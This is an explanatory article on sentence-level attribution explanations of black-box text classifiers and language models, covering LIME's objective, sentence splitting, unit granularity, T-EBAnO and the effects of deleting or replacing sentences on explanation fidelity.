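# Sentence-Level Explanations of Black-Box Language Models and Their Fidelity

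## What sentence-level explanations of a black-box model are

A sentence-level explanation scores each sentence of the input to a text classifier or language model by how much it influenced a particular output. A program computes the scores by deleting or replacing whole sentences, running the model on the altered texts and recording how the output changes. The method is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. Because the method needs only inputs and outputs, it works both on a small sentiment classifier and on a large language model that a company sells access to through an API without releasing the model itself.

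In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), Rychener, Renard and colleagues compare two explanations of why a classifier labelled a film review negative. The word-level explanation highlights only "worst", while the sentence-level explanation highlights the whole sentence containing it. The full sentence shows that "worst" describes the villain, not the screenplay or the story-line. Rychener and colleagues acknowledge that single words are easier to take in at a glance.

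### Terms and procedure

A black-box model is one that a user can query but whose weights, gradients and activations are hidden. Under grey-box access the user also sees the probabilities that the model gives to labels or words, while under text-only access the user sees only the generated text. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it can run on any model. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), for example, applies the same explainer, which removes one part of the input at a time, to six models from two architectural families. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), argues that this property is practical because a team can compare very different models with one tool and use the same tool on classifiers that haven't been built yet.

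These explanations are also post-hoc and local. Post-hoc means that they are produced after training and don't change the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the standard division between local explanations, which concern a single input, and global ones, which describe the entire model. The scores for one review therefore support no conclusion about the next. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter to a model's predictions in general but not to a particular prediction, or the reverse.

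The common procedure has four steps: split, perturb, query and score.

1. A program splits the input into units, the pieces that it will keep or remove as wholes and that receive one score each. A unit can be a word, a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph, and its size is the granularity of the explanation.
2. The program makes perturbations, changed copies of the input in which some units are missing or have given way to a placeholder or other text. Together the perturbations form the neighbourhood of the original.
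3. It queries the model on each perturbation and stores the output, which for a classifier is usually the probability of the label in question.
4. From the record of removals and outputs it computes an attribution score for every unit.

Another review from Rychener and colleagues, of the film *Freeway*, can serve as an illustration. One sentence reads "i wasted enough of my time just sitting through it", and another praises the talent of two of the actors. Suppose that a classifier gives the whole review a probability of 0.90 of being negative. Without the complaint the probability falls to 0.70, and without the praise it rises to 0.94. The simplest scoring rule takes the differences, so the complaint scores +0.20 and the praise −0.04: the one pushed the classifier towards its label and the other pushed against it. (The probabilities are made up for the example.)

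Removing one sentence at a time can understate the importance of sentences that repeat each other. If a review makes nearly the same complaint twice, either complaint may be enough to produce the label, so removing one changes little and both seem unimportant. Many methods therefore remove several units at once, in varying combinations, and fit a surrogate to the results. A surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the black-box model on the neighbourhood. Its weights, one per unit, serve as the attribution scores.

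### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues put the task of finding a good surrogate into one formula:

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \, \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the text being explained, $f$ is the black-box model, and $f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to a given class. $G$ is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models or decision trees, and $g$ is one candidate from $G$. Each candidate takes as input a binary vector rather than the text itself, with one entry per unit, which is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it has been removed. The function $\pi_x$ measures how close a perturbed text is to $x$. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is the infidelity of the surrogate $g$, which is how far $g$ departs from $f$ in the neighbourhood defined by $\pi_x$. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, is the surrogate's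 complexity. The argmin selects the candidate with the smallest sum of the two terms as the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a linear surrogate, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, and the following measure of infidelity:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is a perturbed text, and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The sum adds the weighted squared differences between the model's output and the surrogate's prediction over all the perturbations. $D$ is the cosine distance between texts, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, so that errors on texts close to the original count the most. The complexity term is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so LIME first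 selects $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected words by least squares.

This is the original form of the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. A larger $K$ can let the surrogate follow the black-box model more closely, but it gives the reader a longer list to work through. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off across the field, from highlighted words to explanations in free prose, where more abstract forms are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less.

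Whoever applies the formula must choose words or sentences as the units before the minimisation starts, because the units determine what the ones and zeros stand for. If $\Omega$ counts non-zero weights, it gives ten sentences the same penalty as ten words, even though the sentences take more effort to read. A sentence score is a single number, so it cannot show that two words in the sentence have opposite effects on the model's output.

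Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge limits of this sort. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain because the tone is everywhere in the image. They also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They propose estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed texts and showing the user that estimate with the explanation. However, the estimate covers only the texts in the neighbourhood, and a review with half its words missing may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts on which the model was trained.

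### Fidelity, plausibility and comprehensibility

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Many authors call this faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also uses that term, and uses "fidelity" only for how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's decisions. The paper contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A third property, comprehensibility, is how quickly and correctly a person can read the explanation and use it.

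An explanation can be comprehensible and plausible but still wrong about the model. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) searched for small edits that reverse a model's prediction. One of their models was a sentiment classifier for IMDB film reviews, with a test accuracy of 95.9 per cent, and the edits indicated that it relied heavily on numerical ratings in the text, such as "4/10". A negative review might complain of wooden acting and close with "4/10", and an explanation might give the acting sentence the top score. That explanation is comprehensible because it is one clear sentence, and plausible because bad acting is a good reason to call a review negative. But if the classifier based its label on the rating, the explanation is wrong, since deleting the rating would change the label and deleting the acting sentence would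 not. Readers would have to query the model to discover this, because rereading the explanation would not reveal it.

An explanation can also seem implausible but be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Yet the explanation fitted the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the examples and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation exposed a defect in the dataset that a method favouring sensible-looking words would have hidden.

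Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of fidelity should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They argue that an explanation's usefulness does not show fidelity either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works. They suggest that the most dangerous case may be a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

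A sentence-level explanation can mislead readers by including context that the model does not use. In the "worst villain" example, the classifier was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) working on weighted word counts. A model of this type typically registers that "worst" occurs, but not which noun it modifies. The full sentence helps the reader understand the review, but the reader may wrongly assume that the classifier used the same context.

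### From words to sentences

LIME explained text classifiers by removing words. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form of surrogate, a baseline plus one term per feature:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

The $\phi_i$ are the attribution scores, $M$ is the number of units, and the baseline $\phi_0$ plus the scores of the units present approximates the model's output. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, replaces LIME's rule-of-thumb weighting with one that yields Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. On text, SHAP also usually scored single words or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Double Trouble* (2021) cites a count of at least 25 attribution methods based on the same idea of deleting or replacing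 features.

By then, BERT and related neural networks, which represent each word based on the words around it, had become the standard text classifiers, and two groups independently proposed using sentences as the unit of explanation. Rychener and colleagues argued that randomly removing words breaks the grammar these models depend on and leaves too many combinations to try, so their algorithm, GUTEK, removes sentences instead. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) focused more on the reader. They argued that highlighted tokens are tiring to read because they lack context, often repeat one another and are scattered over the text. They also expected fewer units to give more stable scores, and they tested both token-level and sentence-level explanations on people and by computation.

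Doubts about word-level scores were growing at the same time. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on partly synthetic data, where they knew which words a classifier relied on. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly even on simple cases. This is a reason to check the fidelity of explanations, but because the test concerned words, it isn't by itself a reason to use sentences instead.

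Since 2024 researchers have applied the same procedure to large language models. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapted LIME and SHAP to models that return text instead of a number, with units from paragraphs down to words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove sentences from the documents given to a model with a question and fit a linear surrogate to the probability of the original answer. In their example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 perturbed versions of it were enough to fit the surrogate. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the two single removals added together. A linear surrogate works well when effects add up in this way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues stress that they look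 for the sentences that cause a statement, which may not support it, as when a model misreads a source. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing sources one at a time from a long context, using less computation.

A language model can also be asked to explain its own output. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, reject this approach as circular, because the explanation comes from the process it is supposed to check, and such explanations can be plausible but unfaithful. They instead train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. Once trained, the network needs only the text and no further queries to the model. They describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling, so a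 high score from the network is weaker evidence of a prompt sentence's influence than a change in the model's output when that sentence is removed.

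## Dividing a text into units

A program must divide a text into units before it can remove any of them, and a misplaced boundary affects every later step. Researchers mostly split texts with general-purpose software. Rychener and colleagues use NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. Rezaee and colleagues use spaCy, another Python library, and Zafar and colleagues also suggest it.

### How a sentence splitter works

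The main difficulty is deciding whether a full stop ends a sentence. A program that cut at every full stop would break "Mr. Smith" in two. NLTK's splitter, Punkt, learns the exceptions from a large collection of plain text without marked sentence boundaries. As Willy, Bird and colleagues explain in *Source code for nltk.tokenize.punkt*, it collects abbreviations, pairs of words that often occur on either side of a full stop, such as "S. Bach", and words that frequently begin sentences. In a new text, Punkt considers only full stops, question marks and exclamation marks as possible sentence ends. It uses its lists and the capitalisation of the next word to reject some of the full stops.

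By default, spaCy relies on grammar instead. Its *DependencyParser* identifies how words relate to each other, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. It learns to parse and to split sentences at the same time. As it moves through the text, it can take a "break" action, which starts a new sentence. It can therefore find a boundary that has no full stop, but a parsing mistake can also produce a false boundary. spaCy offers three alternatives: a smaller statistical model that predicts only boundaries, a component that splits at a fixed list of punctuation marks, and a function that users write.

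Both libraries split clean prose well. *Segment Any Text* (Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues, 2024) compared splitters by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are correct) with recall (the share of true boundaries that the splitter finds). On clean English text, NLTK scored 92.2 out of 100 and spaCy's parser 92.9, while a neural network that Frohmann and colleagues trained for the task scored 96.5.

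### Where splitters fail

Abbreviations cause many errors in specialised text. Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025), in *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale*, give the example of a contract clause containing "pursuant to Sec. 4.3(c)", which a standard splitter cuts after "Sec. 4.3". On five collections of legal documents, Punkt's precision was 62.1 per cent and spaCy's about 64 per cent, so more than a third of the boundaries they predicted were false. The researchers compared these tools with their own, one of which uses a list of over 4,000 legal abbreviations. It had a precision of 91.1 per cent, but its F1 was only slightly better than Punkt's (0.725 against 0.708). Those figures imply that it found about 60 per cent of the true boundaries and Punkt about 82 per cent. In an explanation, a false boundary splits one statement into fragments with separate scores,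 and a missed boundary gives two statements a joint score.

Punkt tends to miss sentence boundaries in headings, lists and code because it ignores line breaks. A heading without a full stop becomes part of the sentence below it, a bulleted list without end punctuation becomes a single unit, and a whole block of code can too. Dialogue produces false boundaries instead, because Punkt treats a question mark as the end of a sentence and so separates "Really?" from "she asked".

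A chat prompt can contain all of these at once, for example an instruction in lower case, a list, a pasted e-mail and some code. spaCy's documentation recommends its standard models for news and general web text, and warns that social media and conversational text may need a custom component. In an extreme test, Frohmann and colleagues used text that mixes two languages, with all punctuation and capital letters removed. spaCy's average F1 fell to 12.2, and their best model, adapted to this kind of text, reached 61.7. *Treebanking User-Generated Content* (2020), a survey of grammatically annotated social media text, notes that missing or unusual punctuation makes such text hard to split even by hand, and that some collections keep each tweet as one unit.

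This hotel review shows how a wrong split changes the scores: "The receptionist lost our booking for rm. 12 and then shouted at us. The room was cold. Breakfast was good." Suppose a classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and a splitter without "rm." in its list of abbreviations cuts the first sentence after "rm." The scores are again differences in probability, and the numbers are made up.

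| Text removed | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole first sentence | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| "The receptionist lost our booking for rm." | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| "12 and then shouted at us." | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| "The room was cold." | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| "Breakfast was good." | 0.94 | −0.04 |

The receptionist's behaviour is the main reason for the label under the correct split, but the wrong split puts the cold room first, although neither the review nor the classifier has changed. Each fragment of the sentence about the receptionist scores low because the other fragment still contains a complaint. The fragments' scores add up to only 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the full sentence, so summing them would not repair the error.

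### Unit size and the number of possible texts

The number of units also determines how many perturbed texts exist. Each unit is either present or absent, so a text with $n$ units has $2^n$ versions, including the original and the empty text.

Rychener and colleagues illustrate this with SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its passages have on average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences. With words as units, that gives

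$$2^{137.7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{41}$$

possible texts, and with sentences as units

$$2^{5.1} \approx 34.$$

Twenty queries cover 58 per cent of the sentence-level neighbourhood, but only about $7 \times 10^{-39}$ per cent of the word-level one (the paper's own figure, "less than $10^{-39}$ per cent", is slightly too low). For a passage of five sentences, trying all five removals of one sentence and all ten removals of two takes 15 queries.

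These percentages somewhat overstate the disadvantage of words, because an explainer doesn't need to use every possible text. The number of queries needed to fit a linear surrogate depends on how many weights it has, about 138 for words and 5 for sentences. Twenty queries still can't determine 138 weights without a further assumption, such as that most of them are zero. Computing SHAP's scores exactly, however, does require every subset of the units. Zafar and colleagues note that this becomes infeasible at around 30 units, which produce about a billion texts.

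Dividing a text into sentences solves this problem only for short texts. A text of 20 sentences has more than a million versions, and the 98-sentence Antarctica example from *ContextCite* has about $3 \times 10^{29}$. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) therefore treats coarser units as one of several ways to reduce the computation needed to explain large language models, along with choosing better texts to query.

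### Words, phrases, sentences and paragraphs

A smaller unit locates an influence more precisely, and a larger one preserves more of the context in which the influence arose.

| Unit | What its score can show | What it can hide | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Which term moved the output | Negation and other effects that depend on several words | Tweets and other very short texts |
| Phrase | The effect of "not good" as a whole | How the phrase fits into the rest of the sentence | Long sentences with several claims |
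| Sentence | The effect of a complete statement | Which part of the statement mattered | Reviews, e-mails, short articles |
| Paragraph | The effect of an argument that runs over several sentences | Which sentence carried the argument | Long reports |

Rezaee and colleagues defend using sentences as units by arguing that a sentence is the smallest complete proposition, whereas a single token is ambiguous without the sentence around it. This argument fits "The room was cold" better than "The acting was superb, but the plot made no sense", which contains two propositions that push a sentiment classifier toward opposite labels. Clauses would be a better unit there, but full stops don't mark where clauses begin and end.

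Rychener and colleagues don't recommend sentences for every text either. They think words may be preferable for tweets, where the words depend less on each other. The size of the neighbourhood also matters less there, and a one-sentence tweet would receive only one score, leaving nothing to rank. They suggest paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend strongly on each other. They also consider parts of sentences, but leave open how to find them. Starting with sentences and then examining the words of the important ones would shrink the search, as they note, but removing words would still produce unnatural texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method for language models uses this coarse-to-fine approach.

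Later experiments on long inputs also found no single best unit. *TracLLM* (2025) looks for the parts of a long context that led to a model's output, and by default cuts the context into passages of 100 words. This needs no sentence splitter, but a cut can fall in the middle of a sentence. The method was also effective with sentences and paragraphs. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared words with sentences on 20 conversations between users and AI agents, using three scoring methods. Sentences worked better for two of the methods, but words were consistently better for the third, and raised the recall of the true sources by 0.28 on one of the two datasets. The third method needs more runs of the model as the number of segments grows, which made words impractical for long conversations, so *Tokengeist* uses sentences throughout. All three methods use the model's attention weights, which aren't available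 to a black-box explainer, so the ranking may not hold for methods that only remove text.

### T-EBAnO: units that cross sentence boundaries

A unit doesn't have to be a continuous stretch of text. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, present T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining BlAck-box mOdels), which explains a single prediction with three kinds of unit:

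- **Parts of speech.** All the adjectives in the text form one unit, all the nouns another, and so on for verbs, adverbs and the remaining words.
- **Sentences.** Each sentence is a unit.
- **Clusters of word embeddings.** Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents words. T-EBAnO groups words whose embeddings are similar, and each group is a unit.

Separate software can find parts of speech and sentences without access to the model's internals, but computing the clusters requires that access. For BERT, T-EBAnO adds up the outputs of the last four of the model's twelve layers, compresses the result and sorts the words into clusters with the k-means algorithm. For a text of $n$ tokens, it tries every number of clusters from 2 to about $\sqrt{n+1}$ and selects a cluster that strongly influences the prediction and contains few words. A user who can reach a model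 only through an API can't compute these clusters, even though Ventura and colleagues describe the models they explain as black boxes.

T-EBAnO removes each unit in turn, as well as each pair of units of the same kind. If $p_o$ is the original probability of the label and $p_f$ the probability after the removal, the score is

$$\mathrm{nPIR} = \operatorname{softsign}\!\left[(p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right)\right], \qquad \operatorname{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}.$$

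The first factor is the plain difference used in the hotel example. The second grows when one probability is many times the other, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 counts for more than the difference of 0.09 alone. Softsign keeps the score between −1 and 1. Ventura and colleagues call a unit highly influential if it scores at least 0.5. A unit reaches this threshold if removing it lowers a label's probability from 0.99 to about 0.56, so a unit can be highly influential even if its removal doesn't change the label. The formula requires probabilities, so text-only access isn't enough.

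In one example, BERT labelled the review "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." negative with a probability of 0.99. Removing the first sentence left the label unchanged and scored 0.000, because the second sentence makes the same judgement. Removing the adjectives "awful" and "bad" together reversed the label and scored 0.998, meaning the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.002. Pairing sentences couldn't have helped the sentence-level explanation, because the only pair was the entire review.

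In another example, BERT wrongly labelled a favourable film review negative. Removing one sentence reversed the label, with a score of 0.663, but so did removing both occurrences of the word "there", with a score of 0.651. A reader who saw only the sentence wouldn't learn that the prediction could depend on a word with almost no content.

Ventura and colleagues also counted how often each kind of unit yielded at least one highly influential explanation. They used 400 film reviews with BERT and 2,250 online comments with a toxic-language detector based on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The figures for the comments include pairs of units.

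| Unit | Film reviews, single units | Film reviews, with pairs | Toxic comments | Clean comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 22% | 30% | 76% | 2% |
| Embedding clusters | 75% | 86% | 98% | 12% |

They suggest that sentences do worse on toxic comments because the offensive words are spread over the text. They think the figures for clean comments are low because a comment is clean when it lacks toxic words, so there may be nothing to remove that would change the label. The table shows that single sentences often fail to account for a prediction when the evidence is scattered or repeated. It doesn't show that sentence scores have lower fidelity, because removing every adjective and verb from a long review changes far more of it than removing two sentences, and T-EBAnO picks its clusters from many candidates partly for their strong effect.

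### Choosing segments automatically

Since 2025, researchers have tried to fit the units to the text instead of choosing one size in advance. The simplest method splits the text at signal words. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) divides a language model's written reasoning wherever a paragraph begins with an expression such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Going back". The breaks between segments correspond roughly to changes of direction in the reasoning. Splitting requires only the text, but scoring the segments requires access to the model's internals because the scores come from gradients.

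*Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) divides prompts using rules and a language model. The rules first split the prompt at section headers, list items, delimiters and discourse markers, which handles several cases where sentence splitters fail. The language model then merges fragments that are too short and divides run-on clauses. The method scores each unit by masking it and measuring the average change in error over examples that the prompted model had got wrong. Its scores therefore describe a prompt's effect across many inputs, unlike the local explanations that T-EBAnO and GUTEK produce.

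A trained segmenter can also make granularity adjustable. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) adds a small classifier to a four-billion-parameter language model to estimate whether to cut at each candidate position. A user can get smaller blocks by changing the threshold for a cut or by running the segmenter again on its own output. The segmenter is designed to let a model process blocks in parallel, so a segmentation that works well for this task isn't necessarily good for explanations.

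Asking a language model to rewrite the text with one segment per line is riskier, because the model may alter the words. Frohmann and colleagues told two 2024 models to leave song lyrics unchanged, but the models still altered 1.5 and 2 per cent of the characters. An explanation method that used such altered text would query the black-box model on a text that differs from the original by more than the removed unit. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models still occasionally skip or paraphrase parts of long texts. For spans of more than 200 tokens, its method therefore asks the model only for the numbers of the sentences at which to cut, and a program cuts the original text.

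## Removing or replacing sentences

After splitting a text into sentences, a program can delete one and close the gap, or replace it with a placeholder, words predicted by another model, or a newly written sentence. Each choice gives the model being explained a different text to classify, so the same sentence can receive different scores.

### The out-of-distribution problem

Rychener and colleagues use an imaginary classifier to show the danger of deleting words. It labels the sentiment of every natural text correctly, but gives the opposite label if a text has no verb. It labels "The food was nice." as positive. When an explainer deletes "was", the classifier labels "The food nice." as negative, so "was" appears to be a main reason for the positive label. The score correctly describes how the classifier responds to the broken text, but it is a false explanation of the original prediction,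 because the classifier doesn't behave this way on natural text.

Real neural networks can also make large errors on out-of-distribution inputs. The output may therefore change partly because the altered text is unusual and partly because words were deleted, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

Rychener and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether deleting sentences causes less of this shift. In the first, they took 10,000 passages from SQuAD and computed BERT's embedding of each passage in three versions: the original, one without a randomly chosen sentence, and one without the same number of randomly chosen words. They compared the embeddings using the Wasserstein distance,

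$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\bigl[\lVert x-y \rVert\bigr].$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are two collections of embeddings, and each $\pi$ is a way of pairing the points in one with those in the other. The distance between the collections is the average distance between paired points under the best pairing. The texts with missing words were at a distance of 8.6 from the originals, and the texts with a missing sentence were at 4.1.

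In the second experiment, Rychener and colleagues removed either five words or one sentence from each text and trained a random forest to distinguish the embeddings of altered texts from those of originals. They repeated this for four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and for texts from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit and the *New York Times*. The random forest's accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing when words were missing, but close to 50% when a sentence was missing. With RoBERTa, however, sentence deletion was still detectable, though harder to detect than word deletion.

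Sentences in these Wikipedia passages average about 27 words, so deleting five words removes far less text than deleting a sentence. This makes the second result stronger, because the smaller change was easier to detect.

Neither experiment measured whether a classifier stays accurate on the altered texts. Rychener and colleagues infer that it does, but similar embeddings don't guarantee it. A spam filter might misclassify any e-mail without a greeting. Deleting "Dear Ms Jones, I hope you are well." would barely move the embedding of a long e-mail, yet it would reverse the label, just as deleting the verb did. The random forest's failure also shows only that this detector found little difference, and a classifier may respond to features that the detector missed.

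*Double Trouble* measured how removing words, rather than sentences, affects accuracy. Deleting one token lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film-review sentences, by 4.9 points on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 1.1 points on reading-comprehension examples of about 300 tokens. LIME's perturbations, which lack about half the tokens, lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points respectively. Some of that larger loss must come from missing information, but the figures suggest that the amount of text removed matters as well as the size of the units. An explainer that randomly drops half the sentences removes about as much text as LIME does. Rychener and colleagues' GUTEK limits the damage by removing as few sentences as possible.

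Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise another concern in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance, including the random weights with which training began. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for "excellent", a program replaces the word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word and never appeared in this training. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one model gives the mask token 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80, "excellent" scores +0.65 in the first and +0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

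Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts as well. For every training example, they add a copy with between 50 and 95 per cent of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. However, the method requires retraining the model, so it doesn't help users who have only API access.

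### What a missing sentence does to its neighbours

Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. For example, a hotel review might read: "The website promises a quiet, spotless hotel. A friend warned us that it was dirty and loud. None of that was true." A classifier that interprets the review correctly might give it a 0.85 probability of being positive. The scores are differences in probability, and the numbers are illustrative.

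| Text removed | What remains | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | The warning was false | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Second sentence | The website's promise was false | 0.10 | +0.75 |
| Third sentence | A promise and a warning, with no verdict | 0.35 | +0.50 |

The friend's warning is scored as the strongest reason for the positive label, although it contains the only complaint in the review. Without the warning, "that" refers to the website's promise, and the last sentence turns from praise into a complaint. The classifier has made no mistake, and the altered text is natural, so a test for out-of-distribution inputs would not flag it. But a reader would probably take +0.75 as the effect of the warning itself. The scores of the second and third sentences add up to 1.25, more than any probability can fall. Removing both at once would show that their effects depend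 on each other.

Sentence deletion also breaks other links. If the statement before a sentence that begins with "But" is deleted, the sentence may seem to contrast with a different statement. "Then we complained again" implies an earlier complaint, and if the sentence describing that complaint is deleted, the order of events is unclear. In an argument, deletion can leave a conclusion unsupported or a premise without the conclusion that made it relevant.

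*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) counted such breaks in automatic summaries that copy sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. Annotators examined 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles, and found at least one misleading feature in 30.3 per cent. In 15.4 per cent of all the summaries, a pronoun or similar expression had no clear referent, and in 3.9 per cent it had the wrong one. Connecting words such as "but" lacked their context in 10.7 per cent and created a false connection in 1.1 per cent.

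One of the articles reports that most Everest climbers fail to reach the top but leave their rubbish on the mountain, so an Indian army team plans a clean-up. A summary omitted the sentences about the rubbish, which made the climbers' failure appear to be the reason for the expedition. Such errors are probably rarer when an explainer removes a single sentence, because a summary drops most of the article, so the figures are more relevant to perturbations that keep only a few sentences. The summaries with the fewest problems consisted of the article's first three sentences, which depend on nothing before them.

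### Placeholders

A placeholder is a symbol with no meaning of its own that fills the gap left by a removed sentence. Like deletion, it requires one query per altered text, but it also separates sentences that weren't neighbours in the original. In the hotel review, a placeholder after the first sentence might keep the classifier from connecting "that" with the website's promise, but this isn't guaranteed.

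The replacement symbol can itself affect the output. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." with the padding token, which normally fills unused positions at the end of an input. The probability of "positive" fell from 0.979 to 0.890, so the explanation would attribute the label partly to a comma.

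Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens each time, so that differences in accuracy would come from the method and not from which tokens were missing:

- **Mask token.** This was one of the two best methods.
- **Attention mask.** This setting prevents the model from using the removed tokens, and it was the other best method.
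- **Cutting the tokens out.** With RoBERTa on film reviews, this was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask.
- **Zero vector.** Replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT on film reviews.
- **Averaging over likely replacements.** This was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

A user with only black-box access can't change the model's attention mask or embeddings. The user can type a placeholder, but a model that wasn't trained with that symbol may treat it as ordinary text. To replace a sentence, the user must also decide whether to insert one placeholder or one per word. Using one per word keeps the rest of the text in its original position, but it also reveals the length of the missing sentence.

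Studies of current language models still use different methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that process images and text, replaces words of the question with padding tokens, the practice that Kim and colleagues criticised six years earlier. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses blank spaces. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the tokens, because deleting them would shift the positions of the others. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) inserts a mask embedding and claims that this creates no out-of-distribution artefacts. Hase and colleagues' argument counts against such a general claim, since a classifier's response to a symbol absent from its training depends partly on chance. The mask token did well in their experiment, but they tested only BERT and RoBERTa, which both learned to predict masked words during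 their initial training. Their ranking may therefore not hold for models that have learned only to continue a text.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed avoiding placeholders altogether. Their method, input marginalisation, replaces a token with many plausible alternatives and averages the classifier's outputs:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i}) \; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

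Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is a candidate for the gap. The first factor is the classifier's probability of label $y$ with the candidate in place. The second is BERT's estimate of how likely the candidate is in that position, so likely replacements count more than unlikely ones. The token's score is the log-odds of $y$ for the original text minus the log-odds for this average, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log_2 (p/(1-p))$.

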